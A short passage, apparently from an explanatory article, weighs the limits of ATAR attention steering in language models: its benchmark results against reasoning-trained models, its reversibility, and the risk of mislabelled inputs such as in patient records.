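
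Steering also cannot give a model a skill it lacks. On MATH-500, Phi-4-mini with ATAR solved 62.6% of problems, while the version Microsoft trained for reasoning solved 87.8%. Models with ATAR matched or beat models trained for reasoning on many of the other tests, but Zhang, Tian and Zhang ran every model at reduced numerical precision, which tends to harm long reasoning most.

Switching steering off restores the original model exactly, whereas the attention training by Cho and colleagues made models worse at other tasks. But steering requires a person or program to mark every new input, and a wrong mark in a patient's record could directly affect the diagnosis.
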